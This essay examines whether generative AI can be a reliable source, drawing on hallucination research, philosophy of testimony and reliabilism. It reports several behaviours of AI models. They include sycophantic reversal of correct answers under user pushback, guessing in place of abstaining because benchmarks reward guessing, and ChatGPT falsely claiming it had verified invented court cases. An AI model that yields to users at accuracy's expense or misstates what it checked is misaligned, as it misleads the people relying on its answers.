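# What Could Guarantee That Generative AI Is a Reliable Source of Information

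## How a language model comes to state facts, and what a guarantee would have to do

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many people consult them as they would an encyclopedia and accept the answers. Many of the answers are true, but others are hallucinations, which are plausible false statements stated as fact. Hallucinations tend to be as fluent as the true answers.

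In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A stranger who asked once would have had a single plausible date and no way to test it.

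The pattern is similar for questions about whether two medicines are safe together, where a mistake matters more than a wrong birthday. A 2026 review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, reports that models trained on medical text did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training data ended. A patient asking about two drugs will usually not know whether the pair is a common one.

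### From training text to an answer

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual order of training. A model begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers feed it a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The result is a base model, whose output roughly follows the distribution of its training text.

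A language model picks up facts from its training text rather than having them entered one by one. If many documents continue "Einstein was born on" with the same date, that date becomes the probable continuation, and the model will produce it when someone asks. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added invented facts to the pretraining text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure to a fact raised its probability slightly, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

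A base model is a poor assistant, so developers post-train it to shape how it answers. For the fully open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), post-training means fine-tuning on example answers, then tuning on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo's training used 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining, 150 billion for the intermediate stages and 45 billion for post-training. Because post-training accounts for less than one per cent of the total, most of what such a model can state from memory must come from pretraining. *The Future of Facts* (2026) surveys research that supports this conclusion. Fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to bring out what pretraining has already stored, and adding new facts at this stage is slow and can cause hallucinations.

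Post-training also affects whether a model abstains by answering "I don't know". Kalai and his coauthors argue that it often encourages models to guess instead. Most of the tests that developers try to do well on award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. That may be why DeepSeek-V3 gave dates instead of abstaining.

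Some products add retrieval, in which software looks up documents when a question is asked and gives the model passages from them. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured how much this helps, using nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public. They took questions from Google searches and used ones whose answers occurred in that text. A model with 1.9 billion parameters got about 20% exactly right from memory and about 47% when given a passage containing the answer. Adding irrelevant passages alongside the right one lowered the score. These models are tiny by current standards, and the percentages should not be applied to commercial assistants.

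Training data still influences a model's answers when it uses retrieval. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on passages that contradicted what they had memorised, and found that they tended to favour the memorised fact over the passage when that fact was more frequent, though the effect varied between models. This tendency protects against a false passage but can also lead a model to ignore a correction. The retrieved page may also be false. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

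OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the training text of a current commercial model. It lists more than ten trillion tokens from web pages, partners' archives, users' conversations, work that professionals wrote for training, and synthetic text from earlier GPT models. Because the summary describes these sources only by kind, a reader cannot use it to find out whether the training data contained a particular fact.

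### Four ways the data can fail, and a date

The fact may be absent from the training data. Gu and his coauthors searched nanochat's 97 million training documents for the answers to two standard sets of questions, one of them from Google. They found no document with the answer for about a third of the Google questions. On questions where they found no such document, the 1.9-billion-parameter model was correct 0.8% of the time in one set and 1.5% in the other.

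The fact may be present but rare. In the same experiments the larger models' accuracy more than doubled between questions whose answer stood in one to five documents and questions whose answer stood in more than fifty. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar dependence across a much wider range of models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to specialties with fewer than fifty, and had an automated checker compare each reference with library databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of the references followed a simple formula:

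quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for its coverage in the training data), and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the results. Because S enters as a logarithm, going from 100 works to 1,000 moves a topic as far along the curve as going from 100,000 to a million. Smith and his coauthors suggest that facts share limited room inside the network and interfere with one another, that repetition strengthens a fact's trace, and that a larger network has less interference. They offer this as an account that fits their data, but other accounts might fit it too.

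The formula explains only 60% of the variation across the 16 models. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not fully determine whether a model learns or forgets a fact, and that when the fact appears in training may also matter. A later section explains a mathematical lower bound on errors that links them to facts appearing only once in the data.

Pretraining fits the model to the distribution of text, so if most documents give one date for a battle and some give another, the model assigns some probability to both. Pretraining does not favour a date for being true, but it does well when most documents give the true one.

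The training documents may also agree on something false. Base models can reproduce such errors, a problem Kalai and his coauthors describe as "garbage in, garbage out." Post-training reduces some of these errors, mainly well-known misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but errors that nobody has noticed are harder to remove.

Finally, the training data end at a date that is less exact than it looks. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, but according to the company's training summary, web crawling ran to about May and some data came in as late as 6 August. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 in the system card, the report that accompanies a release. Facts from the last weeks before a cutoff are also likely to be rare in the data, since few people had written about them yet.

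### Reliability and what it is easily confused with

Reliability here means the share of a source's statements, within a stated range of questions, that are true. It can vary greatly with the range. Suppose nine in ten questions about drug interactions concern common ones, and a model answers 99% of those correctly but 30% of the questions about rare ones. Its reliability is about 92% over the whole range, but 30% for someone who asks about a rare combination.

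Abstentions are not statements, and they make published scores harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without search on questions from 41 topics and subtracted the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which gave 0.57. That score is consistent with a reliability of 100% if the model abstained whenever it was not right, and 78.5% if it never abstained.

Calibration is agreement between probability and frequency. Kalai and his coauthors illustrate it with a standard example from the statistics literature, a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still be wrong often. If it attached "40% sure" to every answer and was right 40% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated but a poor reference work, though readers would at least know to doubt its answers.

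Philosophers call an individual belief "safe" if, given how it was formed, it could not easily have been false. Suppose one of DeepSeek-V3's three dates had happened to be Kalai's birthday. A reader who got that date would have held a true belief, but another attempt would have given her a false one, so the belief was not safe. The next section covers the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's argument, which applies this notion to generative AI.

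When people trust a doctor or a historian, they also count on that person's sincerity and on carelessness having consequences. Someone who makes up birthdays, for example, is soon embarrassed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that institutions support the credibility of human experts through peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty. Shao observes that a hallucination often has no identifiable author to challenge.

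### What "guarantee" can mean

The strongest guarantee would make it certain that no answer is ever false. This is easy to achieve for a narrow enough range of questions. Kalai and his coauthors describe a program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it could not answer most of what people ask.

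A more modest guarantee can state an error rate, such as no more than two false answers in a hundred over a given range of questions. This doesn't tell a reader whether the particular answer she has is false. Measuring the rate also requires a reference to check answers against, and the result is only as reliable as that reference. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT-5 on intensive-care patients, used the professional interaction checker UpToDate as its standard.

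The word "guarantee" can also mean that someone answers for errors, as a manufacturer does under a warranty. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline had to answer for its chatbot misleading a customer about bereavement fares. Marchal and her coauthors want similar procedures for AI systems, including public retraction of outputs that turn out to be false. Such accountability doesn't ensure that any particular answer is true, but it gives someone a reason to make answers accurate and gives readers harmed by errors a way to seek redress.

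A reader who cannot check a model's answer needs a guarantee that covers the question she asked and that she can use without already knowing the answer.

### The novice and the experts

People had this difficulty long before computers. In the *Charmides*, Plato asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the modern statement of the problem in *Experts* (2001), where he imagines a novice facing two experts who disagree. She can't use her own opinions on the subject to decide between them, because she has none or rightly puts no weight on them. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to believe one expert over the other.

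Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, assessments by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He is wary of several of them. A quick, smooth reply may indicate mastery, but a practised debater can give one without having mastered the subject, and language models produce smooth replies on nearly any subject.

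Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert believes it, and Y the event that the second does. How far the two opinions together should move the novice depends on this product:

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not-H)]

The left-hand factor is the weight of the first opinion alone, and the right-hand factor is what the second adds. If the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether the claim is true or false, the right-hand factor equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The same holds for any further expert who follows the first in this way. Agreement from the second expert adds support only if that expert had some chance of catching the first one's mistake.

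People often check one assistant's answer by asking another. If the two agree, both answers may still come from a single document, because the models may have learned from the same web pages, and both OpenAI and Anthropic also train on synthetic text from other models. Disagreement can be more informative. When Kalai and his coauthors asked three models for the title of his dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong, but the differences would at least have alerted a reader to a problem.

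Goldman thinks a source's track record may be the novice's best evidence of whether to trust it. A novice cannot verify today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. If a source has repeatedly made correct predictions of this kind, the novice has some reason to trust it on questions she still can't check. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that laypeople do badly when they judge a disputed issue themselves, but doubts that they would reliably do better by judging the experts instead.

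A novice using a language model often has only that one source. It may be able to give its reasons, but she is no better placed to assess them. There are five main views on what could justify trusting it. Some philosophers hold that nothing could, because a generative model is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Others hold that a good enough record of answers justifies belief, however the model produces them. A third view is that a model trained on sound documents is a sound source. Some researchers want each answer to come with its own guarantee, and the system to abstain when it cannot give one. The fifth view is that readers have to depend on independent institutions to examine the system and vouch for it. These views disagree about whether errors would remain if every training document were true, what models state when their data conflict, lean one way or contain planted falsehoods, whether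 test results predict the answer a given reader gets, and whether readers who cannot check answers can use citations and stated confidence.

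## The view that generative AI cannot be a trustworthy source

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI usually gives true answers but argues that people should not trust it. Trusting something involves at least relying on it, and he holds that relying on something is appropriate only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail. He argues that generative AI is reliable but unsafe, because the process that produces its answers operates without regard to whether they are true. He also holds that knowledge requires safety, so people cannot gain knowledge by trusting generative AI, even when its answer is true. He limits this conclusion to current generative systems and to people who have no other grounds for believing the answer.

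### Can a belief be unsafe when errors are rare?

Pritchard separates safety from reliability by imagining a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but a skydiver shouldn't trust it, because very little would have to change for it to stay shut. He adds that skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that a failure could not easily happen, not because the main one often fails.

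This example doesn't quite isolate safety. One failure in a hundred jumps is an appalling rate, and a skydiver could refuse the parachute for that reason alone. A reserve parachute that also opened 99% of the time, and failed independently of the main one, would bring the failure rate down to one in 10,000, improving reliability as well as safety.

Pritchard's lottery example avoids the difficulty because the chance of error in it is tiny. A woman with a ticket for a national lottery thinks about the odds and concludes that she has lost. She is almost certainly right, but Pritchard denies that she knows it, since she would have been wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because such newspapers take great care to print the right numbers. Pritchard thinks his readers would be appalled if an acquaintance tore up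 their ticket after only thinking about the odds, and would protest that the acquaintance didn't know it was a losing ticket.

The chance that a newspaper misprints a lottery result may well be higher than the chance that a given ticket wins. If so, a belief that the ticket lost is more likely to be true when it is based on the odds than when it is based on the newspaper, yet only the belief based on the newspaper counts as knowledge. Anyone who shares Pritchard's judgement about the lottery therefore has to accept that a belief can be unsafe even when the error rate is very low. Computational reliabilists, discussed in the next section, think a good enough track record is sufficient.

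Whether a chatbot's answers resemble the lottery depends on the question. If DeepSeek-V3 had given Kalai's birthday correctly, that would have been luck. But training text names Paris as the capital of France far more often than Berlin, and asking again or rewording the question is very unlikely to change the answer, so a belief formed this way looks safe. Pritchard assesses generative AI as a single source, and asking a chatbot does sometimes yield made-up answers, though asking one about capital cities hardly ever does. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing how broadly to describe a method the generality problem, and Pritchard's conclusion depends on the broad description.

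A belief can be safe even if the believer can't tell that it is. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France may therefore gain knowledge while someone who asks it for an obscure birthday does not, even though the two answers sound equally confident. This narrows Pritchard's conclusion but does little to help a reader who can't check the answer, because she often won't know which kind of question she has asked.

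### Is a language model indifferent to truth?

Pritchard's case for calling generative AI unsafe rests on hallucinations. An expert who makes a mistake was trying to be accurate, and a liar says what he believes to be false. A hallucination fits neither description, and Pritchard attributes it to "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. Models usually give accurate answers because they were trained to imitate experts, but the imitation can also produce wild falsehoods. He points out that a system may describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, even though people cannot tell the two apart. This comes close to demonstrating unsafety directly, since a tiny change is enough to cause the error. However, the example concerns images, and the work he cites for it dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

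Other philosophers make a similar objection, that chatbots produce bullshit. Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, published in 1986, uses the word for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Lying is different, because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. They argue that if a language model has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, it acquired them in training that favoured convincing text, which can be false. They conclude that in both cases even its true answers are bullshit, since the same process produces them. People who accept the argument dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a normally truthful process has briefly gone wrong.

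Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, agrees that a chatbot's sentences "could not be anything besides bullshit". He argues that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world that discourse is about, so telling it to answer truthfully only adds more words to the prompt.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, thinks the charge is partly right. Wind in the trees can sound like someone saying "shhh", but the wind isn't indifferent to truth, because it isn't saying anything. If models have no minds, calling them indifferent may be a similar mistake. She therefore asks how a system is designed instead of what attitudes it has. On her account, a system bullshits "mindlessly" when it answers a factual question and no part of it has assessed whether the answer is true. A plain language model does this by default, but a system that checks its drafts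 against documents, or passes calculations to the software Wolfram|Alpha, does not.

Fisher's standard is easy to meet because it requires only that some check takes place. She says explicitly that the answers need not always be true and that the documents need not be good. A system could therefore stop bullshitting in her sense and still be unsafe in Pritchard's. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, would rather replace the blanket judgement with memorable concepts for particular kinds of bad output.

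Experiments on the internal activity of models also bear on the charge. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to estimate whether a model treated its own answer as correct. The researchers also steered the models by altering the activity. They found that the internal "belief" causally influenced whether a model retracted an answer, and that models failed to retract wrong answers they internally treated as right.

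This is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. A model that keeps a false answer because its internal state marks it as correct has something in common with an honest expert who is mistaken. But when a model retracted an answer, its internal state presumably hadn't supported that answer well, and the model had given it anyway. So a model can contain information about truth that doesn't control what it outputs.

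Magnus anticipates this kind of evidence. He discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model solely on records of the board game Othello and found an internal representation of the board. He replies that an ordinary chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and criticism of Shakespeare's *Othello*, any of which can lead it to a wrong answer. His reply explains why such a representation doesn't guarantee a true answer, but he also concedes that a model trained on text can represent more than which words go together.

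Indifference also seems to come in degrees. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. It found that this training systematically made two small Llama models more indifferent to truth. If training can increase indifference, predicting text is not its only cause, and other training might reduce it.

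### What models do when a user objects

Pritchard's main evidence of indifference is that a model "usually immediately retracts" a false statement when the user points it out. He reasons that someone who was confused would need convincing, and a deceiver would stick to the story. The evidence on current models is more mixed. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* found that models could retract their wrong answers but did so infrequently.

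Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of objection from a user, and asked for the answer again. They measured how much more often the answer changed than it did without the objection. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often, compared with 5 points for a mild challenge that stated no opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had a larger effect (22 points) than the opposite opinion (13 points). Neither objection made Claude Opus 5 change its answer more often.

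Those figures come from moral questions with no agreed right answer, so they measure yielding rather than error. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Pritchard's description fits only some models, so it is weak evidence about generative AI in general.

An objection can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which chat models did this on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and wording, after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made correct answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones.

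Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the length of the reply makes a large difference. He put multiple-choice questions to small open models and answered each response with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before giving its final answer, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers. With up to 1,024 tokens it corrected 43%, and it abandoned 14% of its right ones. The overall effect on accuracy is

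change = (1 − a)·c − a·k

where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected, and k is the share of right answers that it abandoned. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so it gained 14.7 points and lost 9.0, a net improvement of 5.7. Challenging a model helps only if its initial accuracy is below c ÷ (c + k), which is about 76% here. A more accurate model that reacted to challenges in the same way would do worse after them.

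A reader who cannot check an answer sees only that it has changed. In Lee's experiment, about 15 of every 100 answers went from wrong to right and 9 went from right to wrong, so when an answer changed, the new one was slightly more likely to be right. The wording of the reply can also mislead the reader. Another model, OLMo 2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only a fifth of its correct answers. Some of what Pritchard describes as readiness to concede may therefore be a polite opening rather than a retraction.

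Larger models also yield to users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. The models were often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt. Instructing them to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but also made cold or paternalistic replies more common. These results suggest another route to Pritchard's conclusion. If a user's unexplained doubt can reverse an answer, the answer could easily have been different, whether or not the model is indifferent to truth.

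### Can a machine give testimony?

Pritchard also argues that a language model cannot earn the kind of trust people place in one another, because that requires at least believing what one tells others. A model doesn't understand its own output and so cannot believe it, which in his view makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. Even so, people may trust it as they would a person. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, attribute this partly to design, since ChatGPT uses the word "I" and its replies appear word by word, as if someone were typing them.

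Pritchard borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey to show that belief matters. A science teacher who is a creationist teaches evolution accurately and well without believing it. Pritchard thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but he also says they can and should rely on her lessons. If he is right about that, someone who only wants a true answer doesn't need a source that believes it.

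Philosophers call learning something by being told it "testimony", and most think only people can give it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view. Someone who testifies must intend to do so, must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something that can be trusted. On this view, machines meet none of these conditions.

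Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) argue in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* that listeners have a reason to believe what others tell them because misleading people carries social penalties. A doctor who misses a common disease deserves blame, but a driver has no one to reproach when a speedometer fails.

Even if machines can't testify, people may still be able to learn from them. Freiman mentions the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger still has a good basis for believing them. But the railway has an interest in getting its timetable right, while there may be nobody who vouches for the particular sentence a chatbot produces.

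Freiman proposes the term "AI-testimony" for such answers. An AI must generate the statement, no other person may be directly involved in delivering it, and the recipient must experience it much as she would a statement from a person. By his definition, she gains knowledge if these conditions hold and the statement is true. That is too generous, since she could then gain knowledge from a model's lucky guess at a birthday. The definition needs a further condition, such as safety or reliability.

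Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for the answer, but he leaves open how they should share that responsibility. In the Air Canada case, one company could be held to account. It is much harder to say who should answer for a false statement from a general assistant, because the writer of a web page, the people who selected the data and the developers who trained the model may all have contributed to it.

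### Magnus's five ways of judging a source

Even if a reader can hold nobody responsible for a chatbot's answer, she might still judge it for herself. Magnus examines whether five methods that people use to judge unfamiliar websites also work on chatbots.

People often trust a source because of its authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have any, since it handles a quotation from a real document like any other string of words. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. Many assistants can now search for documents, so such a reply might be true today, but a reader would have to check the documents to know.

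Style is a fair guide to a human writer's expertise, because people who learn to write like physicists usually learn some physics too. Language models learn the style directly from text, so their style is not a guide to whether they get the physics right. For a reader who cannot check the claims, judging by style is the weakest of the five methods, and probably the one she is most likely to use without noticing.

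A reader can also ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus tried this on the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers, all his own. ChatGPT told him that the name referred to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can see is wrong from the name itself. Checking plausibility can rule out absurd answers like this one, but passing the check is little reason to believe an answer. People usually signal when they are guessing, and Magnus thinks a chatbot's expressions of confidence have no such connection to its claims.

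The fourth method is to test a source on things one already knows and, if it does well, to trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, in a different sense from the match between probability and frequency. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it answered that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a much-discussed argument that scientists must consider the consequences of being wrong, it often answered well. He then asked how that argument related to the thesis, and it produced several paragraphs, many of them terrible. Someone who knew about inductive risk but not the thesis would have trusted the second answer because the first was good.

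Magnus notes that this example worked with ChatGPT 3.5 from its release through the end of 2023, and it may well fail on a current model. The reason it worked probably still applies. The two topics are closely related, but one has a large literature and the other almost none, and Smith and his coauthors found in 2026 that the references models supply get worse as a topic's literature shrinks. People who test a model on familiar material will tend to choose topics that are well covered.

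The last method is sampling, or consulting several sources and believing only what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. As with Goldman's experts, this is a fair view of what agreement can show but too pessimistic about disagreement. Magnus also asks why a reader who consults traditional sources as well needs the chatbot at all.

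Magnus concludes that the five familiar methods don't provide a reason to believe a chatbot. He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never deserve trust, since there may be other methods, and people can combine these five.

### Could procedures make a model safe?

Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them. He recommends staying alert to hallucinations and checking answers for errors. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, uses a simple model to show how much this can achieve. Suppose that a share a of a chatbot's statements are true, and that a reader correctly recognises any statement as true or false with probability b. She believes the ones that she takes to be true. By Bayes' theorem, the share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

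ab ÷ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and a reader judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, the formula implies that about 93% of the claims she accepts are true. If she cannot tell true from false, b is one half and the figure is 60%, the same as if she believed everything. Iizuka himself warns that people's ability to spot falsehoods may not carry over from human speakers to AI. Pritchard's advice thus helps only people who can check the claims or have someone else check them.

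In Pritchard's newspaper example, the machine that prints the lottery numbers has no concern for truth, but the newspaper is still a safe source because its staff make sure that the numbers are right. A system can therefore be safe even if one part of it is indifferent to truth. Pritchard allows for this when he says that generative AI could become trustworthy, at least as an object, if developers solved the problems that make it unsafe.

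Magnus doubts that generative AI can be a trustworthy source. He points out that Wikipedia became more acceptable partly because it adopted policies that made misinformation harder to introduce. He sees no obvious equivalent for a language model, where human feedback only adjusts what the model has already learned. This overlooks procedures outside the model, such as those Fisher describes. Software could check an answer against reference texts before showing it, and remove or flag whatever it could not confirm.

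An example from Fisher shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether such a procedure is working. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It gave her a detailed account of a garden party in the summer of 1992. In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. ChatGPT seemed to her to have begun checking its answers, but she notes that other users could still get false accounts with the same or similar prompts.

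The newspaper also has an easier task. The lottery publishes an official result, and the staff check their page against it for every draw. Many questions put to a chatbot have no official answer, and the documents that a checking program finds may repeat the error, as the story about microscopic bees did in Google's AI Overview. A provider could come much closer to the newspaper's position on drug interactions or court judgments, where good reference works exist. The reader would still need some reason to believe that the checks took place and covered her question. A newspaper's reputation gives readers that reason, and independent certification might do the same for a model.

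## The view that a good record of answers justifies belief

Someone who reads the lottery results in a good newspaper usually doesn't know how the staff check them. On one theory of justification, she doesn't need to know this to be justified in believing the results. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observed that guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while eyesight, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, a theory philosophers call process reliabilism.

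On this theory, justification comes in degrees. A hiker who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpsed it from far away, because close looks mislead people less often. The process that produces a belief doesn't have to be perfect, so a person can be justified in believing something false. She also doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Goldman mentions people who once had excellent evidence for a belief and have since forgotten the evidence.

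If Goldman is right, whether a language model's answer justifies belief depends on how often such answers are true. It doesn't matter whether the model is indifferent to truth, or whether anyone can explain how it arrived at the answer. Pritchard grants that such answers are usually true, but he also requires safety.

Goldman added that even a belief formed by a reliable process isn't justified if the person ignores evidence they should have used. He imagines a man, Jones, who has accurate memories of being seven. Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that these memories are not real. If Jones ignores them, his beliefs about that time aren't justified, even though his memory is reliable. Similarly, someone who knows that chatbots invent references may not be justified in accepting one without considering whether it is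 real, even if this particular chatbot rarely invents them.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reliabilism cannot explain how human knowledge accumulates, because people improve what they know by reflecting on their grounds for believing it. They give up that reflection when they hand a question to a reliable process. This objection is stronger against a whole society relying on chatbots than against one reader looking up a date. But without grounds for the answers, even that reader has little chance of noticing if an update to the chatbot makes them worse.

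### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, such as those that predict the course of an epidemic. A simulation carries out far more steps than anyone could follow. Durán and Formanek call a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if she cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result. Someone who knows a computer's circuits thoroughly could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do this for an epidemic simulation.

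Their version of the theory, which they call computational reliabilism, amounts to this:

If m is reliable, and S believes p at time t because of m, then S is justified in believing p at t.

Here S is a person, m is a computer simulation and p is a statement about its results. Goldman's original has the same form, but m can be any process that produces beliefs. He counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, which would exclude anything a computer does, whereas Durán and Formanek treat the computer simulation itself as the process.

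They explain "reliable" with Goldman's example of an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make a good cup by luck, but a reliable one is more likely to make the next cup good too.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require researchers to have reasons to trust the method they use to show that a simulation is reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the software that generates the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. Each check may therefore need a further check, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

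### Why it claims to do without transparency

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts it with the view that people should trust an algorithm's output only if they can see how the algorithm produced it. Durán argues that knowing this is not the same as having a reason to believe the output.

Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported a score of 0.954, which he treats as meaning that about 95% of its answers were correct. The score is an area under a curve, which measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals, so the share of correct answers may be lower. An account of which facial features the network used would explain its output, but it would not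 give anyone a reason to think that a particular man was a criminal.

The example is also a problem for the view that a good record is enough to justify belief. Durán denies that the network's score justifies believing its output, because nothing connects the network to what people know about crime. Goldman could reply that the network had a record of separating two sets of photographs, not of detecting criminals. Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set. But if it stayed as accurate on new faces everywhere, believing its outputs would seem to be justified on Goldman's theory, while Durán would still require that connection to what people know.

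Durán therefore treats reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs, not as a record of having produced them. People establish this tendency through what he calls reliability indicators, which he divides into three types:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on material unlike the training data.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns whether the people who build the system have put sound concepts, theories and expertise into it.
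- **The social construction of reliability** is the process of debate, replication and testing by which a community accepts or rejects the system and its outputs.

He argues that good technical performance and sound science can still leave a system unreliable. One network for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors wrongly assumed that it compared patients who received the same care. Giving asthma patients less care because of the low rating would have endangered them.

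Under computational reliabilism, people don't have to trace how a particular output came about, but someone still has to know how the developers collected the data, what they tested and which failures they found. The public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, which lists sources only by kind, provides far less information than this. Durán also gives no general rule for weighing indicators that conflict.

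### The four sources of reliability, applied to a chatbot

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability for scientific simulations: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Much less of each is available for a general-purpose chatbot.

Verification means checking that a program correctly solves its intended mathematical model. Engineers can verify that a chatbot's software multiplies matrices correctly, but not that it answers history questions truthfully, because no mathematical specification of that exists. Validation means comparing a program's results with the world. For a chatbot, this is easier than verification, because testers can ask it questions with known answers and count the errors. But validation also involves extrapolating from the measured accuracy to the conditions in which people will use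 the system. That is harder for a chatbot, which people ask about anything, than for an epidemic simulation with a fairly definite intended use.

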